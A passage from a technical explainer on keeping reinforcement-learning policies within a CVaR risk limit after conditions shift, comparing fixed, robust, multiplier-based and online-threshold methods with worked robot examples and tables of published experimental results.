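The table gives the expected number of failures in each period, assuming that u stays at 1 until the floor gets wet. The tail of 1,000 episodes contains 100 of them, so each failure adds 1 to the CVaR, up to a maximum of 100.

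| Method | First 1,000 episodes | Next 1,000, failure rate 10% | Next 1,000, failure rate 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 20 | 100 | 200 |
| Robust, trained for a fivefold rise | 5 | 25 | 50 |
| Adaptive | 20 | 33 | 34 |

The robust policy does better when the shift is as large as the designer expected, and the controller does better when the shift is twice that size. The controller exceeds the limit in both cases because it slows down only after observing failures.

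How the robust policy's reward compares with the controller's depends on how the policy avoids failures. If it can only drive more slowly, it behaves as if u were 0.25 from the start. With reward proportional to speed, it then loses three quarters of the reward on a dry floor, while the controller loses none. But training might also teach the robot to brake earlier or take a better route, which would reduce reward less.

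A larger step size would speed up the response. With a step size of 0.05, u reaches 0.3 in roughly 50 episodes, with about three failures. But each failure lowers u by almost 0.5, so one failure at u = 0.25 stops the robot for about 19 episodes.

### Stored slack

The calculation assumed that u was exactly 1 when the floor got wet. But on the dry floor at full speed, the surrogate averages only 0.2, so u rises by 0.0005 per episode. If nothing limits u, it averages about 1.5 after 1,000 episodes, even though the robot can't go any faster.

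When the floor gets wet, u has to fall back to 1 before the robot starts to slow down. It falls by 0.0075 per episode, so this takes about 67 episodes and adds about 7 failures. After 10,000 dry episodes, u would be about 6, and the delay would last about 670 episodes and add about 67 failures. Control engineers call this integral windup.

The guarantee for the whole run allows stored slack. The setting returns to 1 just as the CVaR of the whole run reaches 25, so the controller has met the guarantee up to that point.

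Chen and colleagues, who developed RU conformal inference, prevent the build-up by extending the loss beyond the normal range of u. Whenever u is above 1, the algorithm records the maximum loss, regardless of the real loss. In the example, this lowers u by 0.0975, so u can never start an episode above 1.0025. The recorded losses are at least as high as the real ones here, so the bound on CVaR also holds for the real ones.

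The extended loss reduces reward somewhat. After each artificial loss, u takes 39 safe episodes to recover, so the robot drives slightly slower than necessary on a dry floor. Holding u at 1 would also prevent stored slack, just as a floor at zero limits the slack in a Lagrange multiplier.

### What each method offers

The table adds a fourth method, in which the system keeps updating a Lagrange multiplier and retraining its policy during operation.

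| | Fixed CVaR policy | Robust policy | Updated multiplier | Online threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | None from training a neural network; a test can show that CVaR is within the limit | CVaR within the limit for shifts up to k, if the policy meets the stricter training limit | Bounded total violation of a mean limit, in small problems | Realised CVaR approaches the limit |
| Period covered | While conditions match the test | While the shift stays within k | The whole run | The whole run |
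| What it must observe | Nothing after deployment | Nothing after deployment, but the designer must choose k | Rewards, costs and state changes | The true loss after each decision |
| Speed of reaction | None | None; the caution is already there | Slow, because the policy must retrain | From the next decision |
| Cost in reward | Caution suited to the training conditions | Extra caution in every episode | Exploration, and overshoot after a violation | Caution after losses, even if a better policy exists |
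| How it fails | Bad cases become more common | The shift exceeds k or brings a new kind of failure | It responds late, then overshoots | No setting is safe, or feedback arrives late |

*Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) compares robust and adaptive conformal prediction for raising alarms before a collision. The robust version has a slightly stronger guarantee, but only if the new data stay within a set statistical distance of the calibration data, while the adaptive version allows any shift.

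### The nearest experimental comparisons

No published experiment appears to compare a CVaR-trained policy with an adaptive controller on the same shifting system. Sootla and colleagues' car test included both a CVaR constraint and a PID multiplier. The CVaR constraint gave a much lighter tail, but the environment didn't change. Other experiments include a shift but no CVaR training.

*Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the closest match to the three-way example. Zhou, Li and colleagues froze 12 controllers for adaptive cruise control, in which a car follows the vehicle ahead. They added filters that change an action when a model predicts that the car will get too close. The simulated car could be heavier, on a slope, or heavier and on a slope with a weaker response to commands. An episode counted as safe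 if the car always kept a standard following distance.

| Filter | Safe episodes out of 2,400 |
|---|---|
| One model of the car | 1,785 (74.4%) |
| Eight models, fixed safety margin | 2,133 (88.9%) |
| Margin and models updated from recent errors | 2,262 (94.3%) |
| Eight models, larger fixed margin | 2,287 (95.3%) |
| Robust filter, eight models | 2,375 (99.0%) |

The robust filter did best, and its corrections were about as large on average as the adaptive filter's. But the test suited it well, because its eight models included every combination of weight, slope and response in the test. Only small differences in drag and rolling resistance fell outside its set. None of the filters allowed a collision, so the results concern only unsafe distances.

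Adaptation also had no clear advantage over a well-chosen fixed margin. In a separate test of 180 episodes, a fixed margin tuned on development data kept 162 safe and the adaptive filter kept 158, a difference that could be due to chance. The adaptive filter used about 21% less computing time than the robust one. Zhou and colleagues conclude that their evidence doesn't establish a universal advantage for online adaptation.

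Online thresholds look better in an experiment on language models. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) compares a threshold calibrated once with adaptive conformal inference, using a 10% limit on average risk. When the data changed over time, the fixed threshold exceeded the limit in 15 of 25 configurations and the adaptive one in 1. When the researchers calibrated on one dataset and deployed on another, both methods exceeded the limit in 14 of 16 runs. The models' underlying error rates in this second test were between 40% and 84%, and the few runs within the limit answered almost nothing. In such cases, a controller can stay within the limit only by declining to answer almost everything, however fast it adapts.

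Coursey and colleagues tested methods that keep retraining. Their simulated robots lost and regained legs, with a change every million steps, while a speed limit applied throughout. The table gives the average final reward and the total cost per task during training, over five seeds. Safe EWC subtracts a fixed penalty of 5 per unit of cost from the reward and resists changes to network weights that mattered in earlier tasks.

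| Method | HalfCheetah reward | HalfCheetah cost | Ant reward | Ant cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 2,079 | 7,368 | 3,282 | 9,181 |
| Ordinary multiplier | 1,554 | 831 | 2,676 | 1,010 |
| PID multiplier | 1,488 | 577 | 2,689 | 801 |
| Safe EWC, fixed penalty | 1,631 | 393 | 2,690 | 312 |

PID control had a lower average cost than an ordinary multiplier in both tasks, but the fixed penalty reduced the cost further without losing reward. In HalfCheetah, costs varied so much between seeds that the ranking of the methods is uncertain. The difference in Ant is much clearer, but no version used the fixed penalty alone, so the difference may come from the penalty, the protection against forgetting, or both.

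A harder test required a robot arm to move objects without tipping over a coffee mug. Unconstrained PPO completed 89% of the tasks. The ordinary multiplier completed 12% and the PID multiplier 1%, so their lower costs came largely from leaving tasks unfinished. The paper reports total costs, not CVaR.

A policy trained with a safety constraint can be less safe after a shift than one trained without it. *Learning-Augmented Online Control for Decarbonizing Water Infrastructures* (2025) tested learned policies under unfamiliar conditions. At strict safety settings, a policy trained with a limit on expected cost broke the safety requirement more often than one trained without that limit. The paper attributes this to the constrained policy's guarantee, which covered only the training distribution.

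### Choosing among CVaR-trained policies during operation

A system can use more than one policy. In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Zeng and Dixit (2025) trained several policies for a four-legged robot and let it choose among them after deployment.

Five of the policies had a constraint on the CVaR of return, at tail fractions from 0.05 to 0.75, and a sixth used ordinary PPO. As in CPPO, the required CVaR changed with recent results, so it wasn't a fixed safety limit.

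The researchers trained all the policies on flat ground in simulation, then tested them under eight kinds of disturbance, with ten seeds for each policy. No tail fraction was best everywhere:

- With drifting speed measurements, delayed commands, rough ground or random pushes, smaller tail fractions generally did better. In the first two conditions, the policy for α = 0.05 had nearly twice the mean return and CVaR of PPO.
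- With changed friction or outdated observations, α = 0.25 did best.
- With changed motor response or a sloping floor, PPO did best.

The robot chose among policies with a bandit algorithm, a method for finding the best of several options by trying them. The algorithm scored each policy by its average return so far plus a bonus for uncertainty, which shrank as the robot tried that policy more often. The robot ran the policy with the highest score, observed the return and updated the score.

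For the physical tests, Zeng and Dixit used three policies on a flat floor, a ramp, and artificial grass with soft cones hidden under it. The last column shows how often the bandit chose each policy after 5,000 time steps, or about two minutes, averaged over seven trials per surface.

| Surface | Policy | Success | Reward per second | Chosen by the bandit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | α = 0.05 | 100% | 1.05 | 0% |
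| Flat | α = 0.25 | 100% | 1.31 | 0% |
| Flat | PPO | 100% | 1.35 | 100% |
| Ramp | α = 0.05 | 55% | 0.95 | 0% |
| Ramp | α = 0.25 | 70% | 1.32 | 100% |
| Ramp | PPO | 30% | 1.18 | 0% |
| Grass | α = 0.05 | 85% | 1.01 | 0% |
| Grass | α = 0.25 | 60% | 1.14 | 53% |
| Grass | PPO | 55% | 1.09 | 47% |

On the ramp, the bandit found the policy with both the highest reward and the highest success rate. On grass, it rejected the policy that stayed upright most often, because that policy earned less reward. The exact success rates are uncertain because several of them, such as 30%, don't match any whole number of successes in the 15 trials the paper reports for each policy and surface.

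Zeng and Dixit acknowledge that their bandit ignores risk when choosing a policy, and leave a risk-aware version to future work. They also assume that each policy's average return stays the same during operation, so the tests show adaptation to an unfamiliar surface but not to one that changes while the robot is walking.

High past returns could delay the bandit's response to a later change, a problem similar to stored slack. Suppose one policy has averaged a return of 10 over 1,000 trials and then drops to 5, while another reliably earns 8. If we ignore the uncertainty bonus, the first policy's average takes 667 more trials to fall to 8. Zeng and Dixit suggest using only recent trials, which would shorten the delay but require more tuning.

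### Other hybrids

Another approach is to keep one policy and change its tail fraction, α. *Automatic Risk Adaptation in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2021) varied the wind in a navigation task and found that the choice of α strongly affected the failure rate. Its method makes the policy more cautious in risky situations and less cautious in safe ones. Later navigation systems adjust α according to the distance to obstacles or the spread of predicted returns. *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (2026) points out that these systems use a preset rule to set α from such signals, which may not reflect a hidden danger.

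*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to text. One language model takes α as an input and closely matches models trained separately for each value of α. How to choose α for a particular use remains unsolved.

A multiplier can also adjust a frozen policy's action probabilities directly. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called A-Lag, which trains a network to predict the immediate cost of each action. A-Lag then multiplies each action's probability by e^(−λ × predicted cost) and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If two actions are equally likely and have predicted costs of 0 and 1, the costly one's probability falls from 50% to 27% at λ = 1 and to 12% at λ = 2. The method updates λ in the usual way after each episode.

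In five simulated environments with unseen tasks, A-Lag had a lower mean cost than the same kind of policy without the multiplier, but also a lower return in four of the environments. A-Lag predicts only the next step's cost, so it can miss an action that leads to danger later. It also responds to total episode cost, not CVaR. Each task stayed the same throughout its test.

*State-Augmented Learning for Post-Deployment Adaptation of Coexisting O-RAN Applications* (2026) uses a policy to control part of a mobile phone network. Like the policy from Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, it takes the multiplier as an input. Adjusting the multiplier after deployment works if the measured quantity falls as the multiplier rises and if some value of the multiplier brings that quantity to the target.

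A filter around the policy is another option. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) uses adaptive conformal prediction to set the filter's safety margin, calibrating it on data from the current episode so that earlier conditions don't affect it.

### Matching the method to the change

When harm is irreversible, the roughly 14 failures during adaptation may be unacceptable even if the long-run CVaR meets its limit. The designer should prepare for the largest plausible shift before deployment and set a strict limit, since even the robust policy in the example fails 25 times in 1,000 wet episodes. A controller can add protection by lowering u, but it shouldn't be able to raise u again on its own. Starting at 0.25 on the dry floor, u would climb to 1 in about 700 episodes because the controller raises it whenever risk is below the limit.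 A ceiling on u that can be raised only after a new safety test would prevent this.

An online controller handles slow drift better than an abrupt change. *Risk-averse Learning with Non-Stationary Distributions* (2024) shows that when the cost distribution changes, CVaR moves by at most the maximum cost divided by α, times the largest difference between the old and new cumulative probabilities. In the example this bound is 100/0.1 × 0.08 = 80, which equals the rise from 20 to 100. If the same change took 8,000 episodes, the fixed policy's CVaR would rise by only 0.01 per episode. With u starting at 1 and no stored slack, the controller would keep up fairly well. The CVaR at the current expected setting would peak at about 28 and then return almost to 25.

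A sudden change calls for both robust training, which limits the early failures, and the controller, which handles the part of the shift that the designer didn't expect. Suppose the designer trains the robot for a twofold rise in failures, so that it fails in 1.25% of dry episodes, and also adds the controller. After a fivefold rise, the robot has about 5 failures in the first 100 episodes, compared with 7 for the standard policy with the same controller. It also settles at u = 0.4 instead of 0.25, so it can keep driving faster.

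Delayed feedback is harder to handle, especially for methods that must also retrain. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a penalty triggered by violations can lag behind changes in the policy when cost estimates arrive late.

With a delay of 100 episodes, the robot in the example fails about 10 times before u moves, and then u overshoots. With a step size of 0.01, overshoot begins at a delay of about 37 episodes, and beyond about 157 episodes the swings grow instead of dying out. A smaller step size prevents the swings but slows the response further. The designer can instead look for a signal that arrives sooner, such as near misses, or keep the robot at a cautious setting until the true losses are known.
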